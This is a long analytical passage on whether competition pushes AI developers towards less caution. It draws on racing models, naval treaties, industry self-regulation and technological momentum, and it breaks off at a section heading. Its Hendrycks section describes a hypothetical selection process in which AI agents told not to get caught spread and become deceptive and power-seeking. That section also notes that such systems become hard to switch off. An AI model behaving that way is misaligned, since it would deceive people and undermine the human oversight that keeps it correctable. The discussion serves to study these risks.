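A firm that raced in secret for 0.61 units of time would gain a lead of about 0.3 units of capability. Until its rival's response reached the market, its profit would be about 84% higher than under pacing. With this much secret racing, the gain from the lead just balances the expected loss from the race that follows. When the hazard is lower, firms fear the race less, so they need to detect a breach much sooner for pacing to hold.

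At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing can last even if a breach stays hidden for a very long time, because a firm would not benefit from racing even if its rival never reacted. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even at these high hazards. A firm that cannot see its rival's progress may expect the rival to race, and its best response is then to race too. Shortening the lag makes pacing possible in more situations, but it doesn't ensure that firms will choose it.

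Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators. In the model, rivals detect a breach only when the product is deployed, but an outside evaluator could report it long before then.

Faster detection can also have a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that can stop developing but cannot restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually. If news travels fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

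The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is the kind of firm that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, there are two equilibria, stopping at once and racing to disaster, and somewhat faster detection can remove the better one. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait to find out before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse before a large one made them better, but only at intermediate levels of trust.

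### Where the pacing model is weakest

Unlike AI developers, the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know the hazard and agree about it. Suppose B believes the hazard is 0.9 but A believes it is 0.4. A then values racing at about 0.42 and pacing at 0.40, so it races, and no promise or threat from B would change its decision. The example's two cutoffs differ only by a factor of two, and people who work on AI disagree about its dangers by much more.

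A third developer could also undo an agreement between the other two. If it raced while they paced, it would push the frontier above the threshold, and they would fall behind and still face the danger. Their threat to race would deter it only if it, too, preferred pacing to a joint race. The model leaves out both such entrants and any final prize for winning. A firm that expected its lead to become permanent would have less to fear from a rival's response.

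Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If firms moved researchers from capabilities to safety while they paced, g might rise. If it rose to 0.8, pacing would be worth 0.45 in the example. But if safety researchers learn mainly by studying the newest models, pacing could slow their work. If g fell to 0.2, pacing would be worth only 0.36, barely more than the 0.34 from racing at a hazard of 0.9. So the case for pacing depends partly on how developers use the extra time.

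### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty provides a rough check on these ideas. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922 and agreed to limit their fleets, and self-interest was a large part of the reason. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits could work in Japan's favour. Japan would have to accept a smaller navy, but the Americans would have to cut theirs too, and would then be less of a threat in the Pacific. Japanese moderates also feared that an arms race would hurt the economy.

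The treaty mainly capped capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the measure of naval power. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) limited replacement ships to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start building new ones for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate limits.

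Rivals could see most of what mattered. The governments had to tell one another when they authorised a replacement ship, when they laid its keel, and how large it was. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but a battleship is hard to hide and takes a long time to build. The rules allowed a navy to replace a ship after 20 years and to lay the new keel after 17, which suggests a building time of about three years. A rival that noticed a forbidden keel would have had time to respond before the ship was ready to fight. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this means the monitoring lag was short compared with the time it took to gain an advantage. AI developers can gain an advantage much faster, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

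Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not in number. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, no navy was willing to build cruisers smaller than the maximum allowed, and the powers began to compete in building ships of exactly that size. Talks to extend the limits failed in 1927. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. An AI agreement that capped only one visible quantity, such as the computing power used for training, might push developers to compete through better algorithms.

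The battleship limits lasted for more than a decade despite the new cruisers. Fear of a renewed race was only part of the reason, since governments after the First World War were also short of money and under public pressure to disarm. But the limits held best where a breach would have been easiest to see.

Outside threats strained the system in the 1930s. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes efforts to preserve it despite Anglo-American rivalry and, later, threats from Japan and Germany. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, so it was like a new entrant. When Britain objected that France was building more battleships than the treaty allowed, France pointed to the naval agreement Britain had made with Germany in 1935.

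By then Japan had already decided to leave. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its naval leaders no longer accepted a smaller fleet than America's. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, a step that Time magazine said "all the world had long expected", and the limits expired on 31 December 1936. Better monitoring would not have saved the limits, because Japan left openly, after its leaders had decided they would rather risk an arms race than keep limits on their fleet.

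## Does competition weed out careful developers?

Careless developers may grow faster or attract more capital than careful ones, so selection can favor them even if nobody decides to be less careful. Doubt, prizes and the threat of a future race, by contrast, all work by influencing someone's decisions.

In the classic account from economics, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were just lucky, though an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, even if no traveller changed route.

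Firms that lose money disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that it has not adjusted its workforce. The average firm will still come to use fewer workers per machine, because firms that already used fewer workers have lower costs and are more likely to survive. By the same reasoning, the AI field as a whole could become less careful even if every chief executive truthfully denied that competition had changed their company's safety policy.

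In an invented example, careful firms hold 90% of a field and double in size each period, while careless firms grow to 2.4 times their size. The careful share falls to about 59% after ten periods and 19% after twenty. By then no firm has changed its policy, no careful firm has failed, and each careful firm is about a million times its original size. Growth like that could not last, but only the ratio between the two growth factors matters, so the shares would be the same if careful firms grew by 10% a period and careless ones by 32%. If careless firms grew to only 2.1 times their size each period, though, careful firms would still hold 77% of the field after twenty periods.

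If all careless work adds some risk, the field becomes much more dangerous as careless firms take it over. But if the risk depends only on the least careful developer, as Polborn assumes, this shift doesn't add to the risk, because the careless firms were there from the start.

Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival, which can come from luck alone. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair playing until the winner of the first toss was no longer ahead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, the success of one careless firm would be weak evidence that carelessness is an advantage.

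### When developers copy the winner

Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, which would make selection work faster. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built this kind of imitation into a model of an AI race. A population of 100 developers meet in pairs and race to dominate some area of AI. Each follows one of three strategies:

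- Always safe: the developer pays a cost of 1 each round and moves at normal speed.
- Always unsafe: it pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In any round, others may also find out what it is doing, and it then loses that round's income.
- Conditionally safe: it starts out safe, then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round.

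The two developers share an income of 4 each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. Developers then compare results and tend to copy anyone who did better. For instance, a developer has about a 73% chance of copying another whose average payoff is 10 points higher. Developers also occasionally try a different strategy at random.

Suppose the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, an unsafe developer has a 60% chance of a setback, and others catch it half the time. The model's formulas then give these average payoffs per round:

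| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which unsafe development takes over the population, even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe. Conditional safety barely helps, because the prize matters far more than anything a developer can do to its rival during the race.

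Whether competition weeds out careful developers depends on how likely a setback is. When the prize dominates the payoffs, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development. With s at 1.5, that is 33%. But safe strategies spread only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between those two figures, imitation leaves all developers worse off than if they had all developed safely. In the upper part of this range, from about 66%, the game is a stag hunt, and unsafe development spreads because it is risk dominant. Adding more teams raises the upper limit because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins.

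A long race has the opposite effect. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so steady income matters more. With the same risks, a safe developer earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 0.49 against a safe rival and 0.60 against an unsafe one. Careful developers therefore take over. When a setback is unlikely, they may do so even if everyone would have earned more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know roughly how long a race will last before deciding what to encourage.

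That advice counts only the developers' own earnings, so following it may mean taking risks that the public would reject. The model also applies only when there are many races, because developers learn by copying the winners of earlier ones. It could describe competition over successive AI products, but not a race that happens only once.

### From careless firms to careless AI

Hendrycks (2023) gave an early version of the selection argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The paper is mostly about selection among AI systems, driven by competition between companies and between armed forces. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies will adapt them to different uses, build new ones from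 old ones, and copy those that do well.

Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and agents like it will spread. Companies are also less likely to switch off an AI system that their daily operations depend on. Hendrycks expects that, over many generations, the most widespread systems will be deceptive and power-seeking, even though no one wanted them to be.

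Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and could do much more, but their makers understood them less well. This is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that careless firms displaced careful ones, because both kinds switched to the new methods.

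The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks confuses two kinds of selection. Wild animals tend to be selfish because nobody chooses which of them breed, whereas people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. So far people also decide which AI systems to copy, and they can reject the selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Three biologists and AI scholars later criticised the pair's optimism in a journal article on "evolvable AI", and Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes the exchange that followed.

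Breeders can select for any trait they want, though, including aggression in fighting dogs. Customers, investors and governments choose among AI developers, so the result depends on how much they value care. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer despite competition. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers have an obvious reason to avoid a dangerous airline, whereas a company that buys an AI model bears only a tiny part of the risk of a catastrophe. Both industries also had strict regulators. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers do not fully understand it.

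### Do careful firms fail in practice?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from workplace safety. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive and did not last as long. According to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*, the team judged safety by an organisation's history of claims for disabling injuries and counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under new owners. The university release *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020) acknowledges that the data could not explain why organisations with injury claims lasted longer. Still, this is the pattern we would expect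 if competition weeded out careful firms.

One reply is that firms with market power have slack. Alchian himself stressed that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and that the fastest wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". The few leading AI developers may therefore be able to spend more on care than a small business could. However, slack doesn't make that spending profitable, and Pagell and colleagues found that the organisations with the best chances of survival gained most from not being safe. A developer that relies on outside investors for its next data centre may also have less freedom to do this than one with a rich parent company, such as Google DeepMind.

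Another reply is that customers will pay for reliability. In the growth example, suppose this raised the careful firms' growth from 2 to 2.2 times per period, still short of the careless firms' 2.4. After twenty periods, the careful firms would hold 61% of the field instead of 19%. So customers could slow selection considerably without stopping it.

However, customers can reward care only if they can recognise it, and the chemical industry shows how a voluntary scheme can make that harder. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Members assessed their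 own progress, and the association did not require outside checks.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms were in the programme. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

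Members tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members at the start, and they improved more slowly. The difference in progress was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms and between plants, so the programme may not have made members any worse. But none of their tests showed members improving faster. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and after 1990 progress sped up mainly among non-members.

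King and Lenox suggest that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen", making it harder for outsiders to tell careful members from careless ones and to put pressure on the worst. Their study is about free-riding. It did not test whether clean firms went out of business, and they found no sign of clean firms leaving the programme. The study suggests that voluntary AI safety pledges could weaken the rewards for care if nobody checks who keeps them.

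Nuclear power companies seem to have done better at regulating themselves. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who thought the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the chemical association, regulation limited competition among them, and a government agency could punish those that fell short. The body once passed its findings about a plant to the agency, which inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. By 2002 the chemical association had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

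### Selection inside a company

A company can also become less careful because of whom it hires, promotes and loses. Suppose half of a company's recruits are cautious, and bold employees are 20% more likely to win each promotion. Only about a third of the employees promoted four times will be cautious. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, and managers may think they are simply rewarding results.

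Departures can have a similar effect. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned, complained publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. A move like this leaves one company with fewer cautious people and another with more, so it may separate careful and careless developers without making the field less careful overall.

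These departures are public, but a few prominent cases cannot show whether AI companies systematically promote bolder people or whether investors prefer less careful founders. To find out, researchers would need personnel records and details of rejected funding bids, which companies and investors have little reason to share.

### The race to the top

Staff can also push companies to be more careful, if enough of them prefer careful employers. This is part of the argument for a "race to the top", which Amodei set out in full in November 2026. He means that Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible, and that competition will then lead other companies to adopt them. He does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, its practices attract talented people whom other companies also want, and its published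 analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. If this is right, care helps a developer to grow, and competition starts to favour careful developers.

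This account comes from a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may name a safety practice because they have to fit in at Anthropic to get a job there, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company has more influence on the others but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only some of the time. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. He also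 thinks Anthropic sets far too low a standard.

Suppose the total danger is the risk of each advance multiplied by the number of advances developers make before safety research catches up. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic's example makes each advance 20% less risky but its presence makes the field 30% faster, the danger rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If the field becomes only 20% faster, the danger falls by 4%. Amodei's strategy could therefore raise standards everywhere and still leave the world less safe.

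Some evidence suggests that standards have risen. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better safety tools. One such tool is Petri, an AI auditor that tests whether a model will deceive people, sabotage work or help with misuse in realistic situations. Scores improved substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not at xAI. It is unclear from the scores whether Google and OpenAI were copying Anthropic, responding to customers or benefiting from better methods. The scores also measure how models behave in tests, and a developer can raise its scores without slowing down.

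Amodei's argument would have better support if rivals repeatedly adopted a practice soon after losing recruits over it, and kept it even when it delayed a release. Practices that take little effort, such as publishing a test, would be weaker evidence because companies might have adopted them anyway. Researchers could also anonymously survey new employees at Anthropic and the companies it competes with for staff about why they chose their employer. Mowshowitz's objection would gain support if internal plans showed that rivals brought forward training runs or releases when Anthropic moved ahead. Outside evaluators who work inside several companies might be able to check this.

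Researchers would have to track each developer's share of the field's capital, computing power and staff, and measure its care independently, to test whether competition weeds out careful developers. King and Lenox could study thousands of plants because the law required every large one to report its emissions in the same way. There are far fewer leading AI developers, so even with equally good reports it could take years to distinguish selection from luck.

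## What does technological momentum add to competition?

Doubt, prizes and selection all require rivals. But a large technology can be hard to stop even without rivals, for reasons such as the money its owners have spent and the number of jobs that depend on it. The American historian Thomas Hughes called this growing resistance "technological momentum". If AI has a lot of momentum, an agreement that removed every competitive pressure would still leave developers with reasons to carry on.

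### Young systems and old ones

In *Technological Momentum* (1994), Hughes argued that people can shape a technological system most easily while it is small and new, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows and matures. Such a system includes machines and the companies, engineers, colleges and officials that build and run them. It becomes harder to shape once many people have a political or economic stake in it.

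London's electricity supply shows how much people can shape a system while it is young. In the early twentieth century the city had 65 electricity companies, which used 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use several kinds of electricity in a day. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, attributed the difference to Parliament rather than to any weakness in British science or engineering. Since 1882, Parliament's laws had kept electricity companies within the boundaries of parishes and other local governments. This made electricity expensive for Londoners but kept it under local government control.

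By the 1920s the American electricity industry had built up great momentum. The Electric Bond and Share Company, which General Electric had founded in 1905, controlled many local suppliers and rivalled a large railway in capital, customers and political influence. Engineers' specialised skills were worth most if the system kept growing, and engineering schools trained more of these engineers. Hughes thought that only an event as large as the Great Depression could change the course of such a system. In 1935, after investors had suffered huge losses, Congress restricted holding companies of this kind.

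### From explosives to petrol

Hughes first worked out the idea in a study of the German chemical industry. During the First World War, a blockade left Germany severely short of nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives. The chemical company BASF rapidly built large plants that made these compounds from nitrogen in the air, using the recently invented Haber-Bosch process. The process needs high temperatures and pressures, so BASF's engineers had to design very expensive equipment, including compressors more powerful than any built before.

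When the war ended, the plants could make far more nitrogen compounds than anyone wanted to buy, and many skilled engineers had too little to do. Carl Bosch, who had helped invent the process and now chaired BASF's managing board, looked for other uses for the plants and the people. BASF began making synthetic methanol in the early 1920s. In the mid-1920s it started work on making petrol from coal, which became its largest research investment of the Weimar years.

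By the time this research was finished, new oil discoveries and the Depression had made ordinary petrol so cheap that synthetic petrol could not compete. I.G. Farben, the group BASF belonged to by then, lobbied the new Nazi government for high tariffs on imported petrol, according to Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* (2018). The government, which wanted Germany to be self-sufficient, also contracted to buy large amounts of synthetic petrol.

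Competition between firms cannot explain why I.G. Farben kept working on synthetic petrol. Cheap imported petrol gave the company a good reason to stop, and it asked for protection from competition so that it could continue. Rivalry between states did contribute, because a government preparing for war had good reason to want fuel that a blockade could not cut off.

### Would a sole developer find it hard to stop?

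One way to separate momentum from rivalry is to imagine a developer with no competitors and no prospect of any. Momentum is the pressure to continue that this developer would still face, and rivalry accounts for the rest.

The Muscle Shoals dam in Alabama comes close to a real case of technological momentum without competition. The United States government started it during the First World War to power its nitrogen plants, but the war ended before the plants were finished. No rival dam-builder was pressuring the government, but neither officials nor businessmen were willing to leave such a large dam unused. Henry Ford proposed an industrial complex stretching 75 miles along the river, but opponents blocked it. In 1933 the dam became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an enormous programme of power stations, flood control and regional development.

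Nuclear weapons are a less clear case. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and some leading scientists on the wartime bomb project had expected production to end after a few bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, instead expanded the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, persuaded General Electric to operate the plutonium reactors at Hanford, established national laboratories and paid for research at universities. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, so rivalry remained. But Hughes sees Groves as deliberately using momentum to ensure the system survived. Winding it down would probably have been easier in 1945 than in 1947, when many more institutions had a stake in it.

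Contractors, universities and members of Congress also supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that the Reagan administration began in 1983. Hughes thought its opponents could weaken it only once the Soviet Union was no longer a military threat. If so, much of the programme's apparent momentum came from rivalry with the Soviet Union.

### Why it is cheaper to continue than to start

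Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre that costs $1 billion a year to run and brings in $2.5 billion a year for five years. It earns $7.5 billion after running costs, so it loses $2.5 billion overall and would not have built the data centre if it had known. But if nobody would buy the data centre, closing it on its first day would raise the loss to $10 billion. The developer therefore loses least by keeping it running as long as it brings in more than $1 billion a year. This is sound reasoning rather than the sunk-cost fallacy, because the revenue still exceeds the running costs.

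A sole developer would reason in the same way, but the effect can be worse among rivals. In the stag hunt described earlier, two developers got 10 each from joint restraint and 5 each from a joint race, while a lone racer got 8 and a lone restrainer got 0. If restraint also leaves expensive plant idle, the payoff from restraint falls by that cost whatever the rival does.

| Cost of idle plant | Payoff from joint restraint | How sure a developer must be that its rival will restrain |
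|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71% |
| 1 | 9 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 93% |
| 3 | 7 | No degree of confidence is enough |

A cost of 3 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff of 8 from racing alone now exceeds the 7 from joint restraint. Reassurance could have been enough for two developers before they built their data centres, but afterwards they may need an enforced agreement.

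How far this applies to AI depends on what else developers can do with their equipment. They can use many of the same chips to train a more capable model, serve existing customers or run safety experiments, so limiting training would leave less equipment idle than a general shutdown would. The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting navies convert some unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, so they did not have to scrap everything they had paid for.

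### Lenders, investors and staff

Borrowing makes it even harder to slow down. If the developer in the example borrowed its $10 billion at 8%, it owes $800 million in interest every year, however fast it goes. Its annual income of $2.5 billion leaves $1.5 billion after running costs, which is enough to cover the interest. If restraint cut that income to $1.7 billion, it would have only $700 million left and could not pay the interest.

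Shareholders cannot demand interest, but the price they pay for shares includes the growth they expect. Investors who want a return of 10% a year will value a company at $50 billion if they expect it to pay them $1 billion next year and 8% more each year after that. If they expect the same payment next year but only 5% growth after that, they will value it at $20 billion. A developer that slowed down could therefore lose more than half of its market value before its profits fell. This would be especially harmful to a company about to sell shares to the public, which would have to raise less money or give up more of the company.

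A sole developer would owe the same interest and have similarly impatient shareholders. But it could more easily raise prices to make up for lost growth, and it would not have to worry about investors moving their money to a faster rival.

Hughes would also expect the people trained to run a system to defend it. When regulators in the Los Angeles region proposed major environmental measures, oil refiners, carmakers, trade unions and manufacturers of small engines all helped to frustrate them. AI companies' staff have been less united. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked only for the option to slow down, though, and signing did not commit anyone to a smaller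 budget or a lower share price.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that may not be the best.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Before any purchases, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each purchase makes the chosen technology worth 0.5 more to every later buyer.

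At first, all buyers choose the technology they prefer. Once A is five buyers ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. Arthur proved that one technology or the other always wins in this way (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*). With these numbers, it takes 25 buyers on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first three buyers happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 80%.

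The worse technology may win. If each purchase of B added a full point to its value, while each purchase of A still added only half a point, B would be far better in the long run. A would still win if the first five buyers all happened to prefer it, which has a 1 in 32 chance. After 100 buyers, A would be worth about 60, whereas B would have been worth about 110.

Changing course also quickly becomes expensive. In the original version, when A is five ahead, a discount of just over 0.5 would win back the buyers who naturally prefer B, but when A is 100 ahead, the discount would have to be more than 48. Arthur likewise found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in, and that buyers' expectations can strengthen it, since people who think A will win have a reason to choose A now.

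Most of the money, software and trained people in AI now support one broad approach, training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Somebody who invented a design that was easier to control would have to persuade developers to adopt it while it still worked worse than what they had. A developer with no competitors would face that problem too. This lock-in affects what kind of AI gets built more than how fast it gets built. It also helps safety researchers, because a method that works on one company's models has a good chance of working on another's.

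Lock-in gives competing developers more reason to hurry if a small lead today can bring in enough customers to become permanent. Increasing returns then make being first more valuable. This pressure would vanish if there were only one developer.

### Less time to negotiate

AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Amodei says this is happening at Anthropic and across the industry, and gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The employees' statement reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

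Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. Year-long talks that began at the start would span one generation. If they began after three generations, another three would arrive before the talks ended, and the negotiators might be discussing limits for outdated models. A three-month monitoring lag would at first hide a quarter of a generation's progress, but by the sixth generation it would hide all of it.

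Real progress is unlikely to speed up this smoothly, because new chips and long experiments take time however quickly AI writes code. A sole developer could stop between generations more easily, since it wouldn't have to negotiate with anyone, but it would still have less time to study each model before the next one was ready.

Hughes would advise acting early, before the system has gathered momentum. Amodei disagrees in the case of AI, and writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. The philosopher David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. People cannot foresee the harm a technology will do while it is still easy to change, and by the time they can, it has become hard to change.

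Amodei is probably right that safety experiments on today's models are more informative. But other preparations did not depend on having powerful models. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, and governments could have spent the years since 2023 developing them.

### Competition seen from a distance

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that some of what looks like momentum may be competition over a long period. Historians who study a single invention closely usually find people arguing, choosing and changing their minds. Over centuries, however, useful technologies seem to spread almost everywhere, regardless of what anyone chooses. Dafoe thinks both observations can be correct because they are made at different scales.

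Military and economic competition can make a technology's spread look inevitable. A society may reject a powerful weapon or a more productive machine for its own reasons, but neighbours that adopt it may conquer that society, outgrow it or frighten it into adopting the technology too. Eventually nearly every surviving society has the technology. This is the same selection process that operates among firms, acting here on states and economies.

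Japan's experience with guns fits this pattern, because the technology seemed unstoppable only when the country had rivals. After Japan's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, its rulers restricted gun-making, and for two centuries the country faced few foreign threats and did little to improve its firearms. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

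Dafoe's account also covers the part of the I.G. Farben story that competition between firms does not, because the German government was buying petrol with a future war in mind. It explains less about Muscle Shoals, where people found new peacetime uses for the dam. It is also better at explaining where technologies end up over generations than why a particular company cannot slow down this year, which may depend more on the company's debts and data centres.

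The difference affects what an agreement between AI developers would need to include. If their momentum comes mostly from competition, a reliable promise of restraint from every rival would remove most of it. If much of it comes from existing facilities and debt, developers would also need other profitable uses for their equipment, or more time to repay their debt. An agreement made before the next round of construction would cost them less than one made afterwards.

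### Is the direction ever fixed?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie objects to the idea that technologies follow a natural path. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he traced how the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles became steadily more accurate, and argued that this was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. Hughes's 1991 essay describes an earlier part of this research. The laboratory run by the engineer Charles Stark Draper pursued the greatest possible accuracy partly because accuracy was the problem it was best at solving. Other laboratories, working with other government agencies, put more weight on reliability and cost. All of them were in the same arms race, so competition did not determine the direction either.

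Expectations can also produce the trend they predict. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on the most advanced microchips would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies used the forecast to plan research and justify their spending, which in the mid-1990s came to about $1 billion for each of the world's twenty most advanced factories. This spending helped make the forecast come true. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may work similarly if they persuade investors to pay for the computing power needed for that progress. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences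 even if it is false.

But a trend can end even when people believe in it. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to go on getting faster, as they had for decades. The American government was paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in March 1971. By then the programme had cost roughly $1 billion, and two rival aircraft, the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, were already flying. Sunk costs and competition both seemed to favour carrying on, but opponents of the programme's cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere won the vote.

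Boeing's supersonic airliner was still a young system in Hughes's sense when the government cancelled it. It had no passengers, no airline depended on it, and the prototype was unfinished. AI companies already have paying customers and enormous fixed investments, so the airliner's cancellation is only modest evidence that governments could stop them as easily.

Mature systems can change too, and Hughes insisted that momentum is "not irresistible". American carmakers had built large cars that burned a lot of fuel for decades, but after 1970 they moved towards smaller and cleaner ones. Oil prices, imported cars, environmental campaigners, new laws and their own engineers' inventions all pushed them that way. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, extend Hughes's account with later phases in which people reorganise large systems, fight over them or let them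 shrink. The carmakers did not have to stop making cars, however, and it is usually easier to get an industry to change direction than to halt.

MacKenzie's objection applies better to some sources of momentum than to others. A share price that depends on expected growth can fall in a day if investors change their minds, but a loan must be repaid whatever anyone believes. If investors stopped expecting rapid progress in AI, developers would find it harder to pay for the next data centre and might slow down. Those with large debts might instead hurry to sell whatever they had.

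## What do people do when they play a development race?

Experiments can apply the replacement test directly, but their players are mostly students and online volunteers competing for small sums. The results are therefore better evidence of which features of a situation matter than of how often a real company would race.

### Fifteen people who want the same thing

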